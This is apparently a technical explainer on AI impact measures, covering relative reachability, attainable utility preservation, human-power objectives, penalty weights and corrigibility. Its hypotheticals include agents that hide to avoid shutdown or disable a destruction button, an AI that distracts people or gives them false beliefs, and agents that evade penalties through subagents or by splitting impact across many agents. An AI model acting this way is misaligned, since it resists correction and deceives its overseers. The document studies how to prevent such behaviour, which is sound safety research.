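We can compare the two measures in a simplified version of the box world with four states. From Start, the agent can push the box to Side or into Corner in one step, and can't return it to Start from either. From Side, the agent can move the box to Far or push it into Corner, and from Far it can move the box back to Side. The box can't leave Corner. The baseline is Start, and γ is 0.9.

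| Current state | Reach Start | Reach Side | Reach Far | Reach Corner | Unreachability | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Side | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Corner | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.68 |

Unreachability is already at its maximum in Side, so the agent has no reason to take the longer route. For the same reason, an agent that has broken one vase incurs no further penalty for breaking a hundred. With relative reachability, the agent in Side has lost only Start, which contributes 1/4. The penalty is higher in Corner because the agent has also lost Side and Far.

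### What the agent could still achieve

Relative reachability treats each state as a separate goal, whereas *attainable utility preservation* (AUP) allows any goals. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) assume that designers will often give an agent the wrong goal and correct it later. The agent should therefore stay able to pursue the corrected goal, although nobody knows yet what that is. They argue that this is possible because different goals depend on many of the same things. For example, if a factory robot breaks an expensive machine, it sets back every goal that involves something the machine could make.

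So the designer supplies a set of *auxiliary utilities*, which the agent doesn't pursue and which need not include the correct goal. The penalty for action a in state s is

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|, summed over the auxiliary utilities i

where Qᵢ is the Q-value for utility i, the most that the agent could expect of i after that action. The agent then divides the total by a scaling factor. It can learn all the Q-values by ordinary trial and error while it learns its main task.

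For example, suppose one auxiliary utility gives 1 for putting flowers in a certain vase and another gives 1 for opening the garage. Each job takes two more steps after the current one, and γ is 0.9, so a job that is still possible is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73. The garage is locked, and the owner is about to leave with the key.

| Action now | Flowers in vase | Garage open | Penalty for any change | Penalty for losses only |
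|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.73 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sweep around the vase | 0.73 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Knock the vase over | 0 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Take the key | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0 |

AUP uses the "any change" column. It penalises the robot for taking the key even though nothing in the house has broken and the robot has no plans for the garage.

#### Why random utilities can work

Turner and colleagues generated their auxiliary utilities at random instead of choosing meaningful goals like these. Each utility gave every state a number between 0 and 1, and in their experiments five utilities were enough to produce cautious behaviour in small grid worlds.

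For example, suppose the house contains ten objects worth 1 each, which the robot can break but not mend. We give each possible number of intact objects a random utility between 0 and 1, and count only the final state. The best utility the robot can attain is then the highest among the states it can still reach. If there are n such states, this is n/(n + 1) on average.

An untouched house leaves 11 states open, from ten intact objects to none, so the attainable utility is 11/12 on average. Careful breaks one object and leaves ten states open, for an average of 10/11, a loss of 0.008. Fast leaves one state open, for an average of 1/2, a loss of 0.42. If we compared only the utilities of the outcomes themselves, breaking one object and breaking all ten would each make an average difference of 1/3. The random numbers contain no information about how much an object matters, but the measure works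 because a robot that breaks more has fewer states to choose from.

Gamble leaves 21 states open if the coin lands well and one if it doesn't. Its average change in attainable utility is at least 0.19. With a weight of 20, Careful scores about 7.8, Gamble at most 6.2, and Fast 1.7.

#### Other ways to fill the set

Random utilities are impractical in worlds with many more possible observations, because an agent would need a vast amount of experience to learn their Q-values. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) used a single auxiliary utility instead. They trained a neural network to compress what the agent saw during random exploration into one number, and used that number as the utility. They did not hand-pick the utility to discourage any particular side effect.

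Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace AUP's Q-values with any scores that overseers supply, such as a smaller language model's ratings of each proposed action. The penalty is the sum of the absolute differences between each overseer's score for an action and its score for a cautious default, such as deferring to a human. The overseers don't have to agree on what the agent should do. Because the differences are absolute, the penalty also applies to an action that every overseer considers safer than the default. The scores needn't be expected utilities, so the penalty has the same form as AUP's but may not measure a change in expected utility.

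### The future-tasks method

Krakovna and colleagues later derived a similar measure from the idea that an agent should avoid side effects because we may want it to do something else afterwards. If it breaks the vase on its way across the room, it can't put flowers in the vase tomorrow.

At each step, the agent assumes a probability of 1 − γ that its current task ends and a new one begins from the current state. The new task is to reach a state chosen uniformly at random. If the agent needs N steps to get there, the future task is worth γᴺ. The agent receives the average over all future tasks, multiplied by a weight, in addition to its ordinary reward.

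An older method, which rewards an agent only for being able to return to its starting state, is the special case with one future task. It fails if the current task can't be undone. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, and once they are broken, a reward for reversibility doesn't distinguish between broken eggs and a kitchen on fire. With many future tasks, the fire lowers the reward more than the broken eggs do because it rules out many more of those tasks.

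In this basic form, the method gives the agent a reason to take the diner's sushi, since some future task might need it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore add an imaginary reference agent, which starts the future task from the baseline state. The real agent gets its reward only when both have arrived, so the task is worth

V(s, b) = E[γ^max(N, N′)]

where N and N′ are the numbers of steps that the two agents need. If the diner has eaten the sushi in the baseline, the reference agent can never complete a task that needs it, so the real agent gains nothing by saving it.

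If nothing is random, this value is the smaller of the two agents' separate values, γᴺ and γᴺ′. The loss compared with the baseline is then γᴺ′ − min(γᴺ, γᴺ′), the term that relative reachability averages. In the box world, the average value of a future task is 0.90 in the baseline. It falls to 0.65 if the box is in Side and 0.23 if it is in Corner, so the losses are 0.25 and 0.68, as in the table.

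This agreement fails when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a future task takes either one step or three, with equal probability, drawn independently for each of the two agents. With γ = 0.9, an agent that has changed nothing has an expected value of 0.77, because it often has to wait for the other. If it could rearrange the world so that its own journey always took one step, its expected value would be 0.81, so it has a reason to interfere even without a task. Krakovna and colleagues' proof that their method avoids this incentive covers only worlds without randomness. Using the same draw for both agents, as with the shared random seed in the previous section, would remove the incentive here, since both arrangements would then be worth 0.81.

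### One formula for all three

Krakovna and colleagues point out that relative reachability and AUP have the same form:

d(s, b) = Σ wₓ · f(Vₓ(b) − Vₓ(s)), summed over sources of value x

Each x is something the agent might want, Vₓ is how well it could do at x from a given state, and wₓ is a weight. The function f turns each difference into a penalty. The future-tasks method also fits this form if nothing is random.

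| Measure | Sources of value x | Vₓ | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | Every state | Reachability of that state | Losses only |
| AUP | A chosen set of utilities | Best expected total of that utility | Any change |
| Future tasks, without randomness | Possible future tasks | γᴺ for reaching the task's goal | Losses only |

Unreachability doesn't quite fit, because its single goal is the baseline state, which can change at every step.

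The choice of f is independent of the others, so a designer could combine relative reachability with a penalty for any change, or AUP with a penalty for losses only.

#### Losses only, or any change

A penalty that counts only losses protects options and doesn't discourage an agent from becoming better at doing what we want. Turner and colleagues give a reason to penalise gains too. Suppose an agent predicts that its operators will switch it off if it does nothing. Once it is off, it can't achieve anything, so all its auxiliary utilities are close to zero in the baseline. Hiding in the factory raises them all, so a losses-only penalty for hiding is zero, while a penalty for any change is large. A penalty for any change also discourages an agent from collecting keys, money or computing power that it doesn't need.

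The drawback is that AUP also penalizes harmless or welcome gains. A robot that clears a blocked corridor makes many goals easier to achieve, both its own and everyone else's, and AUP may count this as an impact as large as blocking the corridor.

Both versions measure the agent's own abilities, so they also discourage it from giving any up. If the robot already has the garage key, handing it back to the owner lowers one auxiliary utility, and both choices of f penalise this. Counting only gains would remove that penalty, but it would also remove the penalty for smashing the vase. The choice of f also affects whether an agent can avoid the impact penalty by building a subagent.

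### How the measures relate to expected utility

Every Vₓ in the general formula is an optimal expected utility, the most utility an agent could expect if x were its goal. The measures therefore use expected utility in the usual way, but for goals the agent doesn't have.

AUP averages over outcomes before taking the absolute value, so Gamble again gets no penalty if v is the only auxiliary utility and the robot can't change v's value after the coin lands. The remedy is to include auxiliary utilities for which a doubled house can't make up for an empty one, as with Armstrong and Levinstein's set of utilities.

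Turner and colleagues apply the penalty for each action when the agent takes it, so the penalised goal is still an expected utility, as with the per-action penalty at the end of the third section. The penalised goal is also an expected utility under relative reachability if the agent can't influence the baseline, because the penalty then depends only on the state that occurs. An agent may still restrict its own options under this kind of penalty, as the robot did when it blocked its own way south.

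The AUP penalty also depends on the scale of each utility. Multiplying a utility by ten doesn't change the behaviour of an agent that pursues it, because the ranking of the agent's options stays the same. But it makes that utility's term in the penalty ten times as large, so an arbitrary choice of units might make the robot protect the vase ten times as strongly. Dividing the whole penalty by a common factor doesn't help, since the vase's share of the total stays the same. Reachability avoids this problem because it always lies between 0 and 1, but it does so by treating every state as equally important, which is also a judgement about value.

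### Where value judgements come in

A measure that treats every state equally, or scores states at random, depends on how we divide the world into states. Suppose the floor of the house can have any of 1,000 dust patterns, which the robot can rearrange freely, and the house can contain from zero to ten intact objects. There are then 11,000 states. If the robot throws out all the objects, it can still reach 1,000 states. If it instead varnishes the floor, permanently fixing the dust in place, it can reach only 11.

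Without discounting, the robot loses access to 91 percent of the states if it empties the house and 99.9 percent if it varnishes the dust. With random utilities, the average loss in attainable utility is 0.0009 for emptying the house and 0.083 for varnishing the dust, about 90 times as much. The main objection to random auxiliary utilities is that most of the detail in the physical world is like the dust, so utilities drawn at random from all the ways to score that world will mostly reward arrangements of air molecules.

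Describing the world with larger objects doesn't solve the problem. Naiff and Goel repeat an example in which an AI realises that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, and that this will noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. If impact depends on how much mass moves and how far, killing every human would have a trivial impact by comparison. They conclude that a measure of impact must take into account what people care about.

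Lindner and colleagues reach the same conclusion using the example of a chemical plant run by an AI, which can choose between several reactions with different waste products. Its designers reward production and penalise the mass of waste. The reaction with the least waste for its output may produce mostly poison, while another releases a larger amount of harmless oxygen. No penalty weight fixes this, because the AI shuts the plant down if the weight is high and still chooses the poisonous reaction if it is lower. They also worry that a penalty on impact would discourage good side effects, such as removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if the AI found a way to do so at no cost.

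Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2019), goes further in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* and argues that comparing states of the world is a mistake. He had once thought that impact was closely related to changes in the identity of objects, but he quickly found counterexamples, including losing your keys, being locked in a room, failing an important exam and losing much of your memory. Each matters a lot to the person but changes little physically. He thinks people ask how different two states are because that is easier than asking why an event feels important. In his view, impact requires some physical difference, but most physical differences have no impact.

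#### Replies to the objection

We could limit what the agent perceives. If it can't see dust, all 1,000 patterns look the same to it, and they look almost the same to us. But people also care about things that are hard to see, such as poisonous gas in a room, so an agent with human senses might miss real dangers. Lindner and colleagues add that an advanced AI may improve its predictions by changing how it represents the world, in which case its designers would no longer control the level of detail.

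Designers could instead pick auxiliary utilities that cover a broad sample of human concerns, and hope that protecting those protects the rest. For example, an agent that has to keep vases, gardens and bridges usable might also avoid damaging libraries. The resulting measure would not be free of human values, but it may not need to be, as long as it is easier to specify than everything we value. Lindner and colleagues note that AUP lets designers express which effects they dislike, but caution that writing suitable utilities for every state is another chance to make the kind of mistake the penalty was meant to guard against.

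A system could also learn from people which effects matter. Lindner and colleagues describe a method by Shah and others that infers this from the state of the world when the agent arrives, since people have already arranged it to suit themselves. An unbroken vase in the middle of a busy room suggests that people have been walking around it. Zhang, Durfee and Singh instead have the agent ask a human which features it may change, choosing the most informative questions. Lindner and colleagues suggest combining such questions with an impact measure. The agent would then ask for guidance when an action scored high, and the score wouldn't automatically count against the action. This would help with the carbon dioxide, because the designers could approve it.

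There is also an argument that the content of the auxiliary utilities hardly matters. An agent that takes over a city's power supply can do better at almost any goal, even one about dust, and an agent that has lost all its tools can do worse at nearly all of them. Big changes in the agent's power should therefore affect the score whichever utilities the designer chose. The success with five random utilities fits this argument, but it came from grid worlds with only a few objects and no irrelevant details like dust to distort the measure. Even if the argument is right, it covers only changes in what the *agent* can do.

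### Measuring people's power instead

AUP uses the agent's abilities as a substitute for ours. This can fail if, for example, the robot locks the owner out of the house but can still get in itself. It can put flowers in the vase as easily as before and is no nearer to opening the garage, so neither auxiliary utility changes and the penalty is zero. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) also criticize AUP and relative reachability for measuring lost options from the agent's point of view.

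Their alternative, which develops a proposal from Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, counts the goals that people can achieve. A goal is a set of states that somebody might want, such as all the states in which the garden has a pond. A person's capability C for a goal is the discounted probability that they achieve it, which makes it a cross between reachability and attainable utility. The AI doesn't need to know what the person actually wants. It does need a model of how they would act if they wanted each goal, including their habits, mistakes and expectations about other people. The person's power, in bits, is

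I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ, summed over all possible goals g

where ζ is greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham favour 2. Someone who can choose freely among k goals, and is sure to achieve the one they choose, has log₂ k bits. A choice between two certain outcomes is therefore worth 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, is worth log₂(4 · ¼) = 0 bits, because the person can't rely on getting any of them. *Empowerment*, the measure from information theory in the second section, also counts bits, but it assumes that people use their options perfectly. An AI that maximised it would offer as many options as possible. By Heitzig and Potham's measure, a menu can be so long that people start to choose badly and lose power.

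Increasing one person's power can reduce another's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to increase one user's influence over future states in simulated grid worlds that also contained a bystander. They measured the bystander's influence as the mutual information between the bystander's actions and later states, and compared it with the bystander's influence beside an assistant that acted at random. Depending on the conditions, the trained assistant reduced the bystander's influence in 27 to 96 percent of the worlds, although nothing in its goal referred to the bystander, and a more capable assistant didn't always do more harm.

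Yang and colleagues argue that reachability could miss a bystander's loss of control. If an assistant opens and closes a door on its own schedule, the bystander still gets into the next room sometimes, but no longer decides when. But their own measure can't register a loss for a bystander who always does the same thing, even if the assistant removes every alternative, because mutual information is zero for a fixed action.

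Heitzig and Potham deal with bystanders by combining everyone's power in a way that favours the weakest:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), summed over people

With ξ = 1, two people with 1 bit each give P = 0. If one of them drops to 0 bits, P falls below zero no matter how much power the other gains. The AI favours actions that keep P high over the long term. It chooses better actions more often, but it doesn't always take the best one because the measure could contain errors.

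This makes human power a goal, whereas an impact measure restrains how an AI pursues some other goal. The AI has no reason to keep its changes small, and might rebuild a town if that gave the residents more options. Heitzig and Potham mention that an AI could instead pursue a separate task while never letting human power fall below its starting level. That would be much closer to an impact measure, but it might leave the AI with no permissible plan.

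In one of Heitzig and Potham's small mathematical models, a person gives the wrong order 10 percent of the time, and the AI asks for one confirmation before it obeys. In another, the AI usually lets people pause it but disables the button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help. Turner and colleagues wanted to discourage this behaviour when they chose to penalise gains as well as losses. The designers of a power-maximising AI might also consider it a fault, but the AI has correctly followed its goal. Heitzig and Potham have not yet tested the approach in large environments with real people, and they call for independent attempts to break it.

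A measure of people's power also has to separate what they can achieve from what they *think* they can achieve. In the comments under Turner's post, johnswentworth gives the example of people who want ghosts to be happy. An AI could protect their expected success by letting them believe that the ghosts are doing well. TurnTrout replies with the example of a driver who is about to notice that the car is heading for a cliff. Noticing would lower the driver's estimate of what they can attain, so an AI designed to keep that estimate high would have reason to distract the driver. Heitzig and Potham define goals as states of the world, so the distracted driver would not count as powerful. But they expect that their AI might still give people false beliefs about one another when those beliefs help people achieve more of their goals.

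## Combining the measure with the goal and setting its weight

An impact measure affects an agent's choices only if some rule combines it with the task goal. The usual rule subtracts a weighted penalty, U = u − μR. A designer can also give the agent a fixed impact budget, rank low impact strictly above the task, or set a target for the task and use impact to choose among the plans that meet it. To compare these rules in the house example, let R be the expected distance from 10, which is 0 for Wait, 1 for Careful, and 10 for both Fast and Gamble.

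### Penalties and budgets

With a penalty of weight μ, Wait scores 0, Careful scores 8 − μ, and Fast and Gamble both score 10 − 10μ. Careful beats Wait if μ is below 8, and it beats the other two if μ is above 2/9. The robot therefore cleans carefully at any weight between 2/9 and 8.

With a budget B, the robot picks the plan with the highest u among those with an impact of at most B. It picks Careful for any budget of at least 1 but less than 10. A budget doesn't depend on the units of u. If the designer doubles every value of u, the robot with a budget behaves as before, but the robot with a penalty behaves as if μ had been halved.

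But a robot has no reason to save any of its budget. Suppose we add a plan called *Brisk*, with a task utility of 8.1 and an impact of 5. With a budget of 5, the robot prefers Brisk to Careful and causes four more units of impact to gain 0.1 on the task. With a penalty instead of a budget, Brisk isn't the best plan at any weight. Turner proved that, in general, every plan that is best at some weight is also best at some budget, but not the other way round.

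If the budget limits only the *expected* impact, the robot can also gain by randomising. It can choose Fast with probability 4/9 and Careful otherwise, for an expected impact of exactly 5 and an expected u of about 8.9. Mannor and Tsitsiklis found the same incentive to randomise under limits on variance. Here it arises even though the expected distance is linear in probability. The designer can remove the incentive by applying the budget to every possible outcome instead of the average.

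### Strict priorities

A designer who cares far more about safety than about the task might rank low impact strictly above the task. The agent first finds the plans with the least impact, and considers the task only to break ties. This is a *lexicographic* order, like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. In the house, only Wait has an impact of 0, so the robot always waits. If the task comes first instead, the robot considers only Fast and Gamble, and impact can't break the tie because both have an impact of 10.

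A strict order between impact and the goal also breaks the von Neumann-Morgenstern continuity condition, which rules out jumps in preference after tiny changes in probability. An agent that ranks impact first would give up its whole task to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of chipping a cup.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) builds an agent around an order of this kind. A *corrigible* agent lets people correct it or switch it off. Nayebi's agent has five utilities. From highest to lowest priority, they reward waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, having a low impact, and doing the task. The impact term adapts AUP to an agent that can't observe everything. It compares the expected value of each auxiliary utility under the agent's beliefs before and after it acts, and averages the absolute changes.

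The goal is really a weighted sum, α₁U₁ + … + α₅U₅, with the weights far enough apart to imitate a strict order. Task utility lies between −B and B, so the agent can gain at most 2B on the task. If c is the size of the smallest non-zero impact, the weights must satisfy

α₄ · c > 2B · α₅

The penalty for even the smallest impact is then larger than the most the agent can gain from the task. The method needs a bounded task utility and a smallest non-zero impact, because no finite weight is large enough if impacts can be arbitrarily small. In the house, the robot can gain at most 10 on the task, and the smallest non-zero impact is 1, so μ would have to be above 10. But Careful scores lower than Wait at any weight above 8.

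Nayebi's agent can still be useful because it leaves the decision to a human. In the single-step version, the agent proposes an action and waits, and the task goes ahead if the human approves. The proof replaces any message that leads to impact with a truthful message that leads to none, so it assumes that such a message always exists. That may not hold if the approved task changes an auxiliary utility. The agent could then have a reason to pick true statements that make the human refuse.

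The guarantee is weaker over many steps, because later rewards add up and can outweigh a violation now. Nayebi's multi-step theorem requires the safety margin for each of three kinds of failure to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest possible reward in one step, where γ is the discount factor. Nayebi notes that raising the top weight can't meet this requirement if γ is ½ or more, and suggests clipping the rewards.

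The theorem's condition on the impact term is much stricter than that. The margin for impact is smaller than α₄, while the bound on the reward in one step is larger than 4α₄, because it includes α₄ and three larger weights. The condition can hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) < 1, that is, if γ < 1/9. An agent with such a low γ values a reward two steps away at little more than 1 percent of an immediate one at most, so the theorem doesn't cover agents that plan far ahead.

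### Target ranges

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) gives an agent a target instead of something to maximise. The agent tracks *evaluation metrics*, such as the number of apples in the house or the money spent, but doesn't treat more of any of them as better. The user specifies an *aspiration set*, the set of expected totals they would accept. For example, a user might ask for ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for no more than ten euros. The set needs an upper limit as well as a lower one, because an agent that must reach *at least* some value can still maximise.

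Meeting the target doesn't make the agent safe. If the owner asks for an expected u of 8, the robot could choose Fast with probability 0.8 and Wait otherwise. Heitzig's group describes an AI that has to return the Earth's average temperature to its pre-industrial level. It could meet this target in expectation by choosing randomly between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect, with the right probabilities.

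The group's algorithm gives the agent more moderate ways to reach the target. For a single metric, it works like this:

1. For every state and action, calculate the lowest and highest expected totals that the agent could still reach.
2. Give each action its own target, the reachable value closest to the current target.
3. Pick one action whose target is no higher than the current one and another whose target is no lower. Choose between them at random, with probabilities that make the average equal to the current target.
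4. After the action, set the next target at the same relative position between the new lowest and highest totals.

Suppose an agent should bring home 2.5 apples on average from a market that sells one or two packs of three. Staying at home gives 0 apples, and walking to the market gives 3 to 6. The agent can walk to the market and buy one pack with probability 5/6, and otherwise stay at home. It could instead take a bus that reaches the market in time with probability 2/3, which gives an expected total between 2 and 4. The target of 2.5 is a quarter of the way up this range, so if the agent arrives in time, it aims for an average of 3.75, a quarter of the way from 3 to 6. Overall, it still brings home ⅔ · 3.75 = 2.5 apples on average.

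If the agent's model of the world is correct and the first target is reachable, the algorithm meets the target exactly in expectation. Dima and colleagues extend it to several metrics.

#### Low variance as a second criterion

Many plans can meet a target, so the designer can use other criteria to choose among them. One of Dima and colleagues' criteria is a low variance of the total. For a single metric, let δ be the change at this step, V(s′) the expected total from the next state onwards, and M(s′) the expected *square* of that later total. Then

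M(s, a) = E[δ² + 2δ · V(s′) + M(s′)]

and the variance is M(s, a) minus the square of the expected total. M is an ordinary average, so the agent can calculate it backwards from the end, one step at a time, but it has to know how it will act later. A cheaper method is to prefer actions whose own targets are close to the current one.

Suppose the owner wants an expected u between 7 and 9 and an expected v between 8 and 12. The robot could meet both targets by choosing Gamble with probability 0.8 and Wait otherwise, which gives an expected u of 8 and an expected v of 10. But the variance is then 16 for u and 80 for v, while Careful meets both targets with no variance.

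Variance works much better here than as a penalty on its own, because the target for v also limits the expected difference, which rules out Fast. But this protects only what the owner lists. If the only target is for u, a robot can empty the house, stop cleaning when u reaches exactly 8, and have zero variance.

Dima and colleagues also suggest criteria closer to an impact measure. *Disordering potential* is the greatest entropy the agent could cause in future events. Like empowerment, it counts possibilities regardless of how dangerous they are. Another criterion is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the agent's choices and those of a default policy, perhaps one learned from people doing similar work.

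#### Why the criteria stay soft

Dima and colleagues don't want the agent to minimise any of its safety criteria, because that would bring back the dangers of optimisation. Heitzig's group shows how a reasonable criterion can fail. In their example, an agent must gather 14 apples in seven days and can gather at most six a day. One criterion, meant to keep the agent's targets near the middle of what it can reach, makes it gather 6, 6 and 2 apples on the first three days and then rest. Another, meant to discourage extreme amounts on any day, makes it do nothing for four days and then gather 2, 6 and 6.

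Instead, the agent picks an action at random with a probability proportional to

exp(−β · loss)

where the loss combines the safety criteria and β sets how strongly they count. With β = 0.5, an action with a loss of 1 is about 90 times as likely as one with a loss of 10. Dima and colleagues argue that randomness is itself a safeguard, since an action picked at random from the adequate ones is unlikely to be unusually harmful. This depends on most adequate actions being harmless, which may not be true in a room full of vases. A robot that makes thousands of choices will also sometimes pick one with a high loss.

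### Choosing units

A designer can't interpret a weight without knowing the units of u and R. This is difficult with AUP, because the units of its auxiliary utilities are arbitrary. Naiff and Goel give the normalised version, which divides the total change by the total that the agent could attain after doing nothing:

R = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ |Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

In the earlier example with the vase and the garage key, the total after doing nothing is 0.73. Knocking the vase over changes it by 0.73, so R is 1. If we multiply both auxiliary utilities by ten, R stays the same. But if we instead add 1 to both of them at every step, whatever happens, each Q-value rises by 10 when γ = 0.9. An agent pursuing either utility would behave as before, but R for breaking the vase falls to 0.73/20.73, or about 0.035.

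When a reader pointed out this problem, Turner agreed and suggested dividing by the penalty for some mild action. The added constants then cancel in both the numerator and the denominator. He also said that later experiments had made him think the normalisation was unnecessary.

His original proposal for AUP already used a reference action, one that immediately uses up a tiny amount of resources. The penalty for this action is the *impact unit*, and the designer allows the agent N units:

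U = u − (total penalty) / (N · impact unit)

If u lies between 0 and 1, the agent will never choose a plan that uses more than N units, by Christiano's argument from the first section. The weighted penalty therefore also sets a budget, but still gives the agent a reason to use less than the full amount.

The agent must not be able to inflate the unit, since a larger unit makes every plan look less harmful. A reader suggested using the smallest value recorded so far. Turner answered that the agent would provably never increase the unit on purpose.

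A designer could balance the auxiliary utilities against each other by rescaling each one to run from 0 to 1. But if a utility had one outcome with an extreme value, the rescaled values of its ordinary outcomes would be close together, so changes among them would barely affect the penalty.

Target ranges largely avoid the problem of units. If we count money in cents instead of euros and convert the target too, the agent can meet the target in the same way. Dima and colleagues list the total variance as an exception. Counting in cents makes the variance of the money 10,000 times as large, so it could outweigh the variance of everything else in the total.

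### Lowering the weight until the agent acts

Armstrong and Levinstein consider setting μ by trial. The designers start with a weight so large that the AI does nothing, then lower it gradually until the AI does something useful. In the house example, if the designer starts at 1,000 and halves μ each time, the robot waits until μ reaches about 7.8, then starts to clean carefully. If the designer instead subtracts 10 each time, μ goes from 10, where the robot still waits, to 0, where nothing restrains it.

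Armstrong and Levinstein don't consider this method especially safe. The designers don't know how fast to lower μ. They could spend a million steps in the range where the AI does nothing and then skip the safe range in one more step. The safe range may also be narrow. If Careful had an impact of 7.5 instead of 1, the robot would choose it only for weights between 0.8 and about 1.07. With an impact of 8, the range would be empty, and the robot would switch directly from Wait to Fast and Gamble as μ fell below 1.

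#### Turner's conditions

Turner's answer is that a few rough estimates can show whether the safe range is wide enough. Let u run from 0 to 1, and suppose the agent can always do nothing at no penalty. The designers need four numbers:

- *C*, the lowest impact of any catastrophic plan
- *S*, the highest impact of any reasonable plan, leaving out plans that are worse than another without having less impact
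- *a* and *b*, the lowest and highest utilities among the reasonable plans

A catastrophe has a utility of at most 1 and a penalty of at least μC, so it can't beat doing nothing unless μ is below 1/C. The best reasonable plan scores at least b − μS, so once μ is below (b − a)/S, it beats every plan with a utility below a. Between those two weights, the agent chooses a plan that is good enough and not catastrophic. The upper weight is larger than the lower one by a factor of

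(b − a) · C/S

If catastrophes have at least ten times the impact of reasonable plans, and the utilities of reasonable plans differ by 0.3, this factor is 3. The designers can then lower μ by a third at a time without skipping the safe range.

The house example fits these numbers if we divide u by 10 and accept any plan with a utility of at least 0.5. Careful has a utility of 0.8 and an impact of 1, and the two disasters have an impact of 10. In the original units, the conditions guarantee a good choice for any μ between 1 and 3. This is much narrower than the true range, from 2/9 to 8, because we assumed the worst about every plan the designers haven't examined.

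One reason for the extra width is that a drastic plan has to beat the best modest plan, not just inaction. Turner explains this with paid work, where hours play the role of impact. Mowing a lawn pays $20 for one hour, and a newspaper route pays $45 for four. Someone who values an hour at $10 gains $10 by mowing and only $5 from the route. Although the route pays $11.25 an hour, its three extra hours bring in just $25 more than mowing. Similarly, Fast gains only 2 more units of u than Careful, for 9 more units of impact.

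Turner's conditions assume that the impact measure gives catastrophes high scores and reasonable plans low ones. If impact is measured as the expected difference, Gamble has an impact of zero, so C is zero and the guarantee no longer holds. Even a designer who started with a huge μ would get the disaster on the first try.

The conditions also assume a finite set of plans, each with a fixed utility and impact. The safe range is relative, so designers can't use it to choose a starting weight. Turner suggests starting with an allowance equal to the impact of making one paperclip, and increasing it in steps of that size. He accepts that estimates of C/S will remain informal, but thinks they at least direct attention to the right quantity.

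Armstrong and Levinstein's deeper objection is that S may be as large as C. If people can see that an AI has done something, they may report and discuss it, which could affect AI research, economic policy and even philosophy. If R counts all of that, any useful act may have a huge impact, and no weight is both safe and useful. We can use Turner's calculation to detect this problem but not to solve it. AUP may be less vulnerable because it counts only changes in what the agent itself can attain, so a newspaper report about the AI needn't add much to the penalty.

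#### Changing the weight while the agent runs

A reader of the original AUP proposal worried that an agent with bad goals might stay idle while its operators slowly raised N, until N was dangerously high. This could happen if a larger N counts as a gain in power that the agent gets by waiting. Turner replied that the agent judges its future plans by its present N. He also denied that a larger N counts as a gain in power, because the auxiliary utilities don't include the penalty. The reader suggested testing the agent, switching it off, and starting again for the next test.

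The same reader doubted that one weight could suit every situation, because a weight that works for a car in a narrow tunnel might make the car shut down as it approaches an intersection. Turner expected an agent asked to act as a chauffeur to avoid this by building a self-driving car that it could start with a single action. But the agent's usefulness would then depend on delegation, which can also be a way to escape the penalty.

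### Linear and convex penalties

A linear penalty can make an agent's behaviour all or nothing. Suppose there are 100 coins, each of which adds 1 to u, and that taking one has an impact of c. An agent that takes x coins scores

x − μcx = (1 − μc) · x

The agent takes all 100 coins if μc is below 1 and none if μc is above 1. No weight makes it strictly prefer to take exactly ten.

The reader who doubted the single weight made this point about AUP, with money as the example. If the penalty is too high, the agent collects no money, because money increases its power by more than it helps with the task, but if the penalty is slightly below the tipping point, the agent collects all it can. Turner replied that u is bounded, so extra money must eventually be worth less, and that the agent will never use more than N impact units anyway.

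A bounded u doesn't prevent the jump. If we rescale u so that all 100 coins together are worth 1, and each coin uses one impact unit, the agent takes no coins while N is below 100 and all of them once N is above 100. Impact stays within the cap in both cases, but the agent goes from using none of its allowance to using nearly all of it.

A *convex* penalty, which grows by more with each extra unit of impact, avoids the jump. With a penalty of μx², the agent scores x − μx², which is highest at x = 1/(2μ). If μ = 0.05, the agent takes ten coins, and small changes in the weight change this number only slightly.

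But a convex penalty rewards agents for splitting up their impact. The table compares it with a linear penalty of 0.5 per coin, which gives the same result when one agent takes ten coins at once.

| Who takes ten coins | Linear penalty, 0.5x | Convex penalty, 0.05x² |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, all at once | 5 | 5 |
| Ten agents, one coin each | 5 in total | 0.5 in total |
| One agent, one coin a day, with a separate penalty each day | 5 in total | 0.5 in total |

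The last row matters for measures such as AUP, which penalise each action separately. If we squared AUP's penalty for each action, the agent could reduce its total penalty by splitting the same impact into many small steps. The designer can prevent this by squaring the running total instead, but that doesn't help if there are several agents.

Armstrong and Levinstein mention the danger that many low-impact AIs could have a large impact together. Ten agents with the convex penalty would each take ten coins, or all 100 between them. Their penalties would total 50, compared with 500 for a single agent that took everything. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others, but they call this a patch for one problem and don't claim that it rules out other problems.

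A designer can also avoid the all-or-nothing jump by making the goal concave and leaving the penalty linear. Suppose u is 10√X, where X is the number of coins that all the agents have collected, and each agent incurs a penalty of 1 per coin that it takes. A single agent stops at 25 coins, because the next one would add less than 1 to u. Ten agents that share this goal also stop at a total of 25, so splitting up gains them nothing. This works only if every agent has the shared goal and can see how many coins the others have taken.

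## Allowing one intended large effect

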